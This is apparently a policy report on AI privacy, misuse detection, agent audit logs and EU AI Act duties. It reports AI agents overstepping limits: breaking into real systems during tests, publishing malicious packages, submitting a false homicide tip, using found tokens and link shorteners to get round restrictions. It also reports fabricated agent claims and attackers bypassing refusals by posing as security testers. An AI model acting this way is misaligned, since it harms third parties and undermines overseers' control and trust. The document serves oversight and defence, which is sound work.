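If a gate in a system like PCC wrongly blocks a toxicologist, no employee can open the conversation to correct the mistake, so the toxicologist has to disclose it to appeal.

Engineers can't log in and read the requests that caused a security incident. If a jailbreak spreads, the operator may first hear about it from a researcher or a journalist.

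Software updates also take more work. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case retrained its classifiers every day. If a classifier is part of the attested software, each new version needs a new measurement and log entry, and the operator has to retire the old version so that nobody can keep using it.

Tetali also mentions trust boundaries, the lines between the parts of a system that users have to trust and those they don't. These can be hard to see from outside. An app maker can use the same Apple programming interface to reach PCC or another company's model, and someone using the app may not know which one is answering. In Apple's *Privacy and Security Group Lab* (2026), an Apple engineer explained that PCC's guarantees don't cover the other company's model.

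### Rules that nobody sees at work

A gate that blocks harmful requests is also hard to correct when the operator can't read the conversations. The operator can train it on invented examples, as Anthropic did, and pay people to attack it. Totals could show how often it blocks requests. But the operator wouldn't see which innocent questions it was blocking or which attacks were getting through, unless users reported them. eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private* raises the question of who can scrutinise an AI system when even the company that runs it can't see what people asked it.

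One approach is to make an exception to user privacy in serious cases. OpenAI's long-term plan for ChatGPT, quoted in *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, would let automated systems alert "a small, highly vetted team of human reviewers" to threats to life and a few other dangers. OpenAI has also advertised for a researcher to build auditable mechanisms "triggered only by harm signals".

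*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* is sceptical of exceptions that let a company read messages meeting certain criteria, because the company could later widen the criteria. Attestation could help if the criteria were part of the attested software, because changing them would produce a new measurement. Outsiders could easily compare old and new criteria written in plain language. But a classifier is a file of numbers, so they might see that it had changed without being able to tell what else it now caught. The essay suggests that companies report how often they use such exceptions, in a form that outsiders can verify. A sudden rise would at least give people a reason to ask questions.

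### How much outsiders can check

Outsiders also can't yet check the software as thoroughly as Tetali's argument requires. Attestation shows that a server is running a particular program, but researchers still have to work out what the program does. That is much easier if they can compile the source code themselves and get an identical program. Dittmar and colleagues couldn't do this with PCC, because Apple publishes only part of the source code. They had to reverse-engineer the software on Apple's devices, and some of what they found differed from Apple's documentation. For instance, "one-time" tokens worked between two and five times.

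Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in Meta's system, eight of them severe. In one case, the servers loaded some settings after taking the measurement that the phone checks, so a malicious insider could have added code that recorded messages without failing the check. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It did not fix the other eight, which were minor, and explained why. The auditors concluded that such systems can protect privacy, but only if the company gets many details right.

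The public log also has to work. In May 2026 the security firm Secorizon examined 40 sections of the log for Meta's system, according to TechRepublic. It found that 30 had never moved past their initial state and that nobody had set up the other ten. The findings raised doubts about whether outsiders could have detected a change, but they didn't show that Meta could read any conversations.

Google's similar system, Private AI Compute, also uses relays and anonymous tokens. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) reports that auditors found a way to identify some users from the timing of traffic through the relay. Google considered the risk low because many people use the system at once.

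The chips have weaknesses too. Meta acknowledges that AMD's protections don't cover some attacks that infer secrets from how a processor behaves, and that data travels unencrypted between its NVIDIA processors when several work together. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* cites research in which attackers with physical access defeated protections from AMD, Intel and NVIDIA with equipment costing less than $1,000. Apple tries to make such attacks harder by photographing the components of its own servers in high resolution before the servers are sealed. It also has an outside observer monitor the checks made when the servers reach the data centre.

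## Coding agents used for cyberattacks and what developers detected

Anthropic can read much of what passes through Claude Code, its coding agent, whereas Apple and Meta have built cloud services that prevent their own staff from reading users' requests. Since 2025, Anthropic has published accounts of how attackers used Claude Code and when the company stopped them.

### An espionage campaign run through Claude Code

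In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using Claude Code to break into organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into "a handful" of them.

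The operators chose the targets. A program they had built divided each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave these to several copies of Claude, which looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. The operators mainly approved the big steps, such as moving from studying a network to attacking it, or choosing which data to take. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

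Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and to be testing defences. Each task also looked legitimate on its own, as PromptLock's tasks had.

Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. The company doesn't say which system detected it or when the attack began, so outsiders can't work out how long it went unnoticed. Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

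By then the attackers had taken data from some victims, and they seem to have passed their access on to other teams. Banning an attacker from Claude doesn't remove them from a network they have entered. Only the victim can do that, so warning the victims was probably at least as important as banning the attackers.

Claude sometimes told the attackers it had obtained passwords that turned out not to work, or presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check everything it reported, which slowed them down. These errors also make the host's records less reliable, because an investigator who reads that the model broke into a server has to check whether it did.

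### Attacks on other people's accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Several of the attackers used API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers.

One attacker, a French-speaking "hacktivist" (a politically motivated hacker), worked alone in the spring of 2026 and attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the companies that supplied their software. The hacker wrote a program to find API keys that businesses had accidentally left in public software packages. The program then rotated requests among the keys so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic.

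The hacktivist delegated much of the work to agents, which examined the targets' systems, reviewed code and checked findings. Claude also helped write and debug an exploit that used a previously undocumented flaw to get into websites. The hacktivist used the stolen data to build a service that let people search for supporters of a political movement by name.

The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the attacker had got into at least 14. The attacker took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of data, including records of party donors and members, and student applications, some of them from minors. Anthropic says it disrupted the campaign but doesn't say what led it to discover it.

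Banning the account does little good here because it belongs to another victim. The host can cancel the stolen key, but the attacker has others. Using several keys also spreads the evidence across several customers' accounts, as the criminal in the parcel-company example did with two accounts. The host could still connect the requests if they all concerned the same 42 organisations.

A second case shows how little time a host may have. Anthropic found several criminal groups that it suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. In one break-in, the attackers went from one stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. AI agents did nearly all the work in another operation, which collected login tokens from more than 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours.

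These criminals also stole AI keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. They took more than a terabyte of data from one technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic banned accounts and contacted governments, other companies and victims to help limit the damage. Anthropic doesn't say what triggered detection in this case either. A host that noticed the stolen key within a day would still have been too late to help a victim who lost control in three hours.

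### What an agent shows its host

Someone who asks a chatbot for a malicious program reveals what they want to build, but they don't have to name a victim. An agent needs to know which company to attack before it can break in. The results of its tool calls go back to the host, so the host may receive the target's address, the commands, the error messages and some of the stolen data.

This is how Anthropic could count the hacktivist's targets and warn organisations during the 2025 campaign. The Iranian hackers who used Gemini revealed their server's address by mistake, but agents routinely send this kind of information to their hosts.

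A host can also see preparations that victims cannot. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's coding agents monitored whether security products recognised its malware. When a product did, the agents rewrote the malware until it was no longer recognised. The host can see all the failed versions, while an antivirus company sees only the version that reaches a customer's computer. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic links the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government has connected to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

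A long task history also shows the order of events, which helps a host recognise an attack made of ordinary-looking steps, like the one on the parcel company. In the 2025 campaign, information carried over from one session to the next over several days, so the host needed to keep enough text to link the sessions.

The same history can be too long for anyone to read. At its peak, the 2025 campaign made thousands of requests, at several operations per second. Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the data during its investigation. A high request rate shows that software is sending the requests, but it doesn't show bad intent, because honest programmers also run several agents at once.

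Legitimate security testing is even harder to tell apart from an attack. The 2025 attackers relied mostly on standard open-source tools that professional testers also use, and the host usually can't see whether the target gave permission. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program helps, unless an attacker steals a vetted tester's key.

### What 832 banned accounts show

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) goes beyond individual cases, which don't show what attackers usually ask for. It covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards found some of the accounts, and Anthropic's investigators found others. The researchers summarised what each account did and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques.

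| What the account used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or information | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening a target's defences | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

Of these accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to help develop malicious software. The percentage doesn't apply to all banned accounts, and it doesn't show that the software worked or that anyone used it against a victim. The category also included tools for managing accounts automatically and for avoiding a method that websites use to recognise browsers.

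The researchers included only accounts that had left enough detail to classify, a small fraction of the millions that Anthropic bans. An account banned after a classifier blocked its first request would probably have left too little to study, so the sample probably overrepresents people who got a fair amount done before Anthropic stopped them. The selection may also help explain why 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, since an agent leaves a much more detailed record than a short chat.

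Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. The share scoring medium or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the increase. They also saw more people using the model for work inside a victim's network, so the rise is probably at least partly real.

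The score measures how worrying an account's activity is, not how likely an attack is to succeed. Someone who builds working malware can score highly even if the researchers know of no victim. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move between computers inside a network averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Some of that difference probably comes from how the score is calculated, since it counts the model's contribution and the attack's impact.

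The 2025 espionage campaign received the study's maximum score of 100 but used only 30 techniques. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. A system that flagged accounts for using many techniques would have flagged harmless-looking amateurs along with the most dangerous group in the sample. The spies stood out because they had connected their techniques into an operation that ran mostly by itself. Guru and colleagues say that Anthropic is developing ways to detect signs of this pattern, such as long sequences of unsupervised steps and decisions by the model to change course during an attack.

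### An influence campaign seen through its internal reports

Even a developer that detects an operation may see only a small part of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes two covert influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign content in most of the Russian campaign's activities. The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior whom OpenAI could not identify.

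The campaign aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and influence politics there. Its operators ran a supposed research centre through an invented person called Mia Clark, and the centre's employees in the region apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seemed to be original research by these employees. OpenAI could not have detected those articles by monitoring its models, because people had written them. The operators did use ChatGPT for some propaganda, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

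The internal reports gave OpenAI an unusually good view of the campaign's aims, but the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to look for outside evidence. In one case, the operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press. It rated the campaign 5 on a six-point scale of how far influence operations spread, its highest rating so far. The amount of content a campaign makes with a model is therefore a poor guide to its reach.

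(The Iranian campaign was more visible. Its operators used ChatGPT to refine articles and write to editors under seven false names, and OpenAI identified almost 100 published articles.)

One organisation can also buy models from several developers. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology, a Russian influence network, paid for both ChatGPT and Claude. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could see the other's customers, but a tip from the project led Anthropic to an account that produced propaganda for a radio station in the Central African Republic. OpenAI saw signs that Politology might also be behind the Latin American campaign but couldn't confirm it.

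### How much the reports can prove

Companies decide which cases to publish. Anthropic says that the cases in its September report "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. These cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are. The reports also can't include misuse that the companies missed. If Anthropic reports twice as many cases next year, the increase could come from more attacks or better detection.

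Developers have an interest in how they present these attacks, because a report about stopping spies makes the model look powerful and the company look responsible. *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* records scepticism about the 2025 campaign. Anthropic's report on that campaign contained no technical traces, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other security teams could look for in their own records. The September 2026 report provides such traces for several cases.

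Outside evidence supports some of the developers' accounts. In July 2026 Microsoft described the method the Russian espionage group used to steal data through hotel Wi-Fi. Researchers investigating attacks on South Korean banks found Claude Code session histories in directories the attacker had left open, according to Bot Mutiny, so the agent's records on an attacker's machine can sometimes help investigators. This evidence makes it hard to dismiss the whole problem as marketing, but it doesn't show what proportion of attacks the developers catch.

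The September report found no misuse of Claude Fable or Mythos apart from one case of distillation. This is weak evidence that Anthropic's classifier gates work, because Fable was available for only a little over two of the nine months the report covers. Attackers may also have preferred cheaper models, or used Fable without Anthropic noticing.

Attackers can also switch models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to use several AI models. Someone banned from all of them can combine an open-weight model with a publicly available attack framework such as PentAGI, which Anthropic says provides much of the software that the attackers it detected used to direct their agents. A fall in detected misuse could therefore mean that attackers had given up or that they had moved to models where no developer could detect them.

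### What bans still achieve

Attackers work hard to get access to closed models, which suggests that losing it sets them back. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but the group failed. Criminals also buy and sell stolen AI keys, which they would have less reason to do if free open-weight models worked as well for them.

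The trade in stolen keys also makes a ban easier to recover from, because a banned attacker can buy another key. The published cases don't show how long a typical attacker takes to regain access. A ban may end the project of a beginner with one account, but it is probably a brief nuisance for a state intelligence service, which has the money and staff to open new accounts or run a model itself.

An investigation's findings can remain useful after the attacker has found another account. Anthropic used its findings to improve its classifiers and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies. Sharing intelligence can help people who have never used Claude. One ShinyHunters affiliate broke into a software provider and took data from about 200 of its customers, who might not otherwise have learned soon that they were affected.

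If the host bans an attacker immediately, it may never learn who the other victims are or which other accounts the attacker controls, but if it waits, the attacker may break into another organisation. During the ten-day investigation in 2025, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them instead of waiting until it understood the whole campaign. Banning accounts immediately seems right for attacks that can succeed in a few hours, unless the host can warn the targets while it continues to watch the attacker.

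## Agents that exceeded their instructions and the records they left

The agents in those attacks did what criminals and spies told them. Agents can also do damage that nobody wanted. In those cases there is no attacker to ban, and the people responsible may not know anything has happened until they read the agent's records.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes several such cases among the company's own agents. Models ran commands on somebody else's server, got around restrictions on data, and submitted forms on real websites, including one that went to the Philadelphia police.

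### A false tip about a murder

In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, was running an automated test in which it had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

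One of the pages was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information, that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and that the police should get in touch. The page did not describe the killer. The model left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July.

The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records only after Anthropic told them about it. Anthropic calls the impact of all these cases minimal. The tip's impact was minimal only because the spam filter caught it. A detective who took it seriously might have spent days looking for a witness who didn't exist.

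Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police say the company told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, but Anthropic gives the date as 8 October. They also met on the 8th, so they may be counting different conversations. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

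### Why nobody noticed sooner

Anthropic had a transcript of the run. It began searching old transcripts on 23 July, five days after the tip, but it was looking for something more serious. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and got into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic wanted to know whether Claude had ever reached the internet from a cybersecurity test that should have been sealed off.

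Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. In each, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the tests, left the model with internet access, although the prompt stated that there was none.

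In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs, took login credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real and carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to get further in. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

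Anthropic identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review and contacted the victims three days later. The two it could reach hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic concedes that live monitoring would have exposed the open connection sooner, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed their logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's search had missed a batch of transcripts, which it found in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. The batch contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. At one minute each, reviewing them would take one person about 77 years of full-time work, so a company with this many records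 has to use software to choose which ones people read.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, reports that Anthropic moved on to milder cases only after finding nothing else as serious. This order was sensible but probably explains much of the delay, because a search for break-ins would miss a form that an agent filled in on an ordinary public page. The nine days between discovering the tip and telling the police are harder to excuse, because Anthropic could have forwarded the text immediately and finished its technical review afterwards.

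### What a useful record holds

To reconstruct an agent's actions, an investigator needs more than a list of the pages it visited. These are the main items an audit log for an agent should contain, with what is known about the police tip:

| Item | Question it answers | The police tip |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | What did somebody ask for? | Invent tasks for random web pages and perform them |
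| Model version | Which model acted? | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Tool calls and results | What did the agent do, and what came back? | It opened the page, filled in the form and submitted it |
| Permissions | What was the agent able to do? | Use the live internet, including forms |
| Approvals | Did a person agree to this step? | The test ran automatically |
| Time | Which records held by others match? | 18 July, 11:27 p.m. |
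| Agent identifier | Which agent was it, and who runs it? | The tip gave no name or contact details |

An agent's permissions need to be recorded separately from its instructions because the instructions may misstate them. Someone who read only the prompts from the July incidents would wrongly conclude that the models had no internet connection.

The model's written reasoning is worth keeping too. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. Without this text, an investigator would see that the model had uploaded malware but would have to guess why.

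A full transcript also makes experiments possible. In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mostly on the test set-up and less on the models. It later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic now describes the models' behaviour as misaligned but narrow in scope, and says Claude never tried to conceal evidence. Another agent might try, so the log should be kept where the agent can't change it.

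### Five steps and three sets of records

Anthropic could reconstruct the police tip fairly easily once it looked, because it had set the task, operated the agent software and hosted the model. Usually different parties do these things, and each has only part of the record.

Suppose a landlord runs agent software on a laptop and the model runs on its developer's servers. The landlord asks the agent to find out why a boiler keeps failing and to draft a complaint to the manufacturer. The agent takes five steps:

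| Step | Software on the laptop records | The model's host receives | The manufacturer's site records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the maintenance file | The file's text, with tenants' names | The same text | Nothing |
| 2. Opens the complaints page, which requires a login | The page | The page, as the software returned it | A visit from the laptop's internet address |
| 3. Finds a password in the landlord's notes | The password | The password | Nothing |
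| 4. Logs in | A successful login | The software's report of a login | A login to the landlord's account |
| 5. Submits the complaint, adding that an engineer has inspected the boiler | The text, and the landlord's click on "Allow" | The text, and the software's report that it went through | The text |

No engineer has inspected the boiler, and the landlord asked only for a draft.

From its own records, the manufacturer would conclude that the landlord had lied. Nothing in them points to an agent.

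The host can see that the landlord asked for a draft and that the model made up the inspection. But it can't confirm that the complaint reached the manufacturer, since it knows only what the software reported. It also doesn't see the landlord click "Allow", so it would probably conclude that the agent acted entirely on its own.

The laptop has the fullest record. It includes the landlord's click, but can't show whether the landlord read the complaint first. The landlord can edit or delete the record, and has a reason to if the manufacturer alleges fraud.

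An investigator with all three sets of records could match them by time and work out nearly everything. If the host had agreed to zero data retention (ZDR), it would delete its copy soon after answering. If the landlord used a downloaded model, there would be no outside host, and the only record beyond the landlord's control would be the manufacturer's, which points to the wrong culprit.

### Identifiers and shared incident reports

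An *agent identifier* would fill some of the gap in the manufacturer's records. Chan and colleagues proposed in *Visibility into AI Agents* that agents attach identifiers to what they send, so that the recipient knows it is dealing with an agent and can find out which one. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) also proposes shared systems outside the agents. Some would tie an agent to a person or company legally responsible for it. Others would collect incident reports or help undo an agent's actions.

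If the tip had carried an identifier, the police site could have rejected it automatically or sent a complaint to Anthropic in July, though perhaps nobody would have complained about a tip in the spam folder. Outsiders do sometimes contact Anthropic. The October disclosure also covers Claude's use of link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for reading web pages, and Rijo notes that the operator of one of them, da.gd, contacted Anthropic.

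Identifiers work only if whoever runs the agent software cooperates. The landlord could remove the identifier, and a criminal would. A website could turn away agents that lack an identifier, but it would first have to tell them apart from people, which is hard when an agent uses an ordinary browser. So identifiers are most useful for agents whose operators mean no harm.

A permanent identifier would also let websites track one person's agent across the internet. The software could avoid most of this by using a new identifier for each task, which only its operator could connect to the user. These identifiers would work much like the safety identifiers OpenAI recommends to firms like the one behind the study-help app.

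The events of July are good evidence for sharing incident reports. Anthropic found its three break-ins three days after OpenAI disclosed its own, and might not have looked for them otherwise. Anthropic has since encouraged other developers to do similar reviews.

Rijo points out, however, that Anthropic's October report doesn't give the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed or the share of runs affected. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an agent does something like this once in a thousand runs or once in ten million. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the disclosure but told TechCrunch that it underlined the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

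Customers also have little information for comparing agents before they buy one. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 30 leading agents for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, using public information and correspondence with the agents' developers. They found that most developers share little about safety, evaluations or effects on society.

### Stopping an action before it happens

A perfect log of the boiler complaint would help the landlord and the manufacturer resolve the matter afterward, but preventing the complaint from being sent takes a control that works before the tool call runs. Permissions limit which files and tools an agent can use. An approval step makes the agent wait for a person before it does something consequential. Network limits restrict which addresses it can reach, and a stop control ends a run that is already under way.

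A working network block would have prevented all four of Anthropic's break-ins, whatever the models concluded about being in a simulation. It wouldn't have suited the test that produced the police tip, because that test needed real web pages, but a rule in the agent software against submitting forms would have prevented the tip.

According to a Korean forum summary of the October report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network boundaries might have prevented some of the failures. But people give agents vague tasks every day, so the company also relies on training and classifiers.

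Instructions are a weak control on their own because a model that can't complete a task as given may work around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls "persistence". For example, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's scientific tool for an analysis but couldn't reach it. Although nobody had asked it to attack anything, it found a script on the university's server that returned any file on request, used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server.

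In another case, Mythos 5 was helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project. It found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search the agency's database without paying the fee. A website can set its own permissions, but it can't easily detect unauthorized use of a valid token or password.

Anthropic has since added controls that act during a run. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either, it blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Separate monitors read transcripts afterwards.

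After the October cases, Anthropic built further tooling, which blocked all of them when tested. The result is encouraging, but the test was not hard, since Anthropic already knew what the tooling had to catch. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It took some public evaluations offline or stopped running them, and began moving internal agents to centrally managed infrastructure.

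Anthropic can impose all of this because the agents run on systems it controls. When the agent software runs on the user's own machine, the controls are divided:

| Control | User, or an employer that manages the machine | Model's host | Site the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Can restrict files and tools | Can restrict only the tools it runs itself | Can restrict what an account may do |
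| Approval | Can require a click before certain steps | Can train the model to ask, but can't make the software wait | Can ask for confirmation, for example by email |
| Network limits | Can block addresses | Can limit only its own tools | Can refuse traffic from an address |
| Stopping a run | Can close the program | Can refuse the next request | Can end the session or reject the form |

The host can also use a classifier to block a tool call before it reaches the software, though the classifier can judge the call only by the customer's description of the tool. With a downloaded model, the user has the host's powers, and only the site can still impose safeguards from outside.

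Approval steps protect people less than they appear to. If the software asks the landlord about every file and page, the landlord will soon click "Allow" without reading. The software should probably ask only before steps that are hard to undo, and show the exact text the agent is about to send.

Logging and prevention should also not depend on the same switch. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case involving conversations with contractors rather than agents. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use turned off both the logging and the blocking by Anthropic's chemical and biological weapons classifiers. If the logging had stayed on, somebody might have noticed much sooner that the classifiers weren't blocking anything.

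### Other people's data in the log

An agent copies whatever it opens, whereas people who use a chatbot choose what to paste into it. The laptop now has a second copy of the landlord's password and the tenants' names, and the host may have a third, even though the tenants never agreed to use an AI model.

The transcripts of Anthropic's break-ins presumably contain credentials and other data from companies that had no part in the tests. METR needed transcripts to check Anthropic's account, so an outside review meant giving more people access to that material. Anthropic said in July that it would publish a lightly redacted transcript of the PyPI attack, but that it couldn't yet release the others without exposing the organisations affected.

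Better software can keep some of this data out of the log. It can enter a password into a login page itself, so that neither the model nor the host receives the password. It can also record a file's digital fingerprint instead of its text. The fingerprint shows which version of the maintenance file the agent read, without revealing the tenants' names. However, an investigator might want to know whether the file mentioned an engineer, because if it did, the model may have misread the file rather than made the engineer up. The investigator can't tell from the fingerprint unless someone still has the file.

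Deleting logs sooner also protects privacy, but it would have hidden the police tip from Anthropic. If Anthropic had deleted the transcript after 30 days, it would have been gone by 17 August, six weeks before the company found it. The police would have had an anonymous message in a spam folder and no way of knowing that a model had written it. Much the same could happen today with a customer's agent under zero data retention (ZDR).

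Anthropic could keep its test transcripts for months with fairly little loss of privacy because, to its knowledge, none of the October cases involved customer data. Customers' own agents handle far more personal material. Where the law leaves the choice open, a reasonable compromise is to delete the files and pages an agent read after a few weeks, but keep a short entry for each consequential action for much longer. The entry would record what the agent sent, when, to whom and with whose approval. Such an entry would have been enough to identify the Philadelphia tip and warn the police. But somebody has to decide in advance which actions are consequential, and the instructions for the July test didn't mention forms.

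## How law divides duties among developers, hosts and deployers

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, places most of its duties on two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has somebody develop it, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. This includes a company that gives away its model's weights. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, as a hospital does when it uses AI software on its wards. For some uses of AI, the Act will soon require logs that companies can now keep or delete as they like.

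This makes "deployer" narrower than it usually is in the AI industry. Under the Act, the firm that built the study-help app on OpenAI's API is a provider, because it sells a system under its own name. A school that buys the app is the deployer, and OpenAI is the provider of the underlying model. The Act has no separate role for a host, so a cloud company that runs someone else's model has duties only if it fits a role the Act does define, such as distributor or component supplier.

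### How a user becomes a provider

The Act's heaviest duties apply to *high-risk* systems, which are defined mainly by their purpose. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses such as hiring, credit checks and sorting emergency patients. AI also counts as high-risk in products that already need an outside safety assessment, including many medical devices.

An organisation becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital that told its staff to use a general chatbot to rank emergency patients would probably become the provider by changing the chatbot's purpose. The chatbot company would then no longer be the provider of that system.

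The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, requires the original provider to help the new provider with documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing. The original provider owes none of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The hospital could therefore have a provider's duties but little of the information it needs to carry them out.

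*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May. Under these, a disclaimer doesn't keep a general-purpose system out of the high-risk category if the company's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable.

The Commission's 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold for models, as opposed to systems. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a Llama model for less than $200, which is far below the cost of a third of the original training. So by this test, someone who removes a model's safeguards this way and posts the result doesn't take over the developer's duties.

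### Logs for high-risk systems

Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. According to RGPD's online copy of *Article 12*, the records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article doesn't list what a system for sorting patients has to record, so a log could satisfy it without containing every prompt.

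Article 19 requires providers to keep these logs, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, in both cases only for logs under their control. Deployers must keep them for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise (RGPD, *Article 26*), and Article 19 sets the same minimum for providers. Six months would have been long enough to preserve a record of the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic found after 72 days.

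Architecture matters under the Act mainly because of the word "control". Where a system runs largely determines who has the logs, although it is not a criterion for classifying the system as high-risk.

### Duties for general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties. They must document the model for regulators, give companies that build on it the information they need, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

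A developer that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and basic technical information, is excused from the first two duties. It still has to deal with copyright and publish the summary. The exemption makes some sense, because anyone can examine published weights. But the weights don't show how the developer tested the model or where it tends to fail, which a hospital would want to know.

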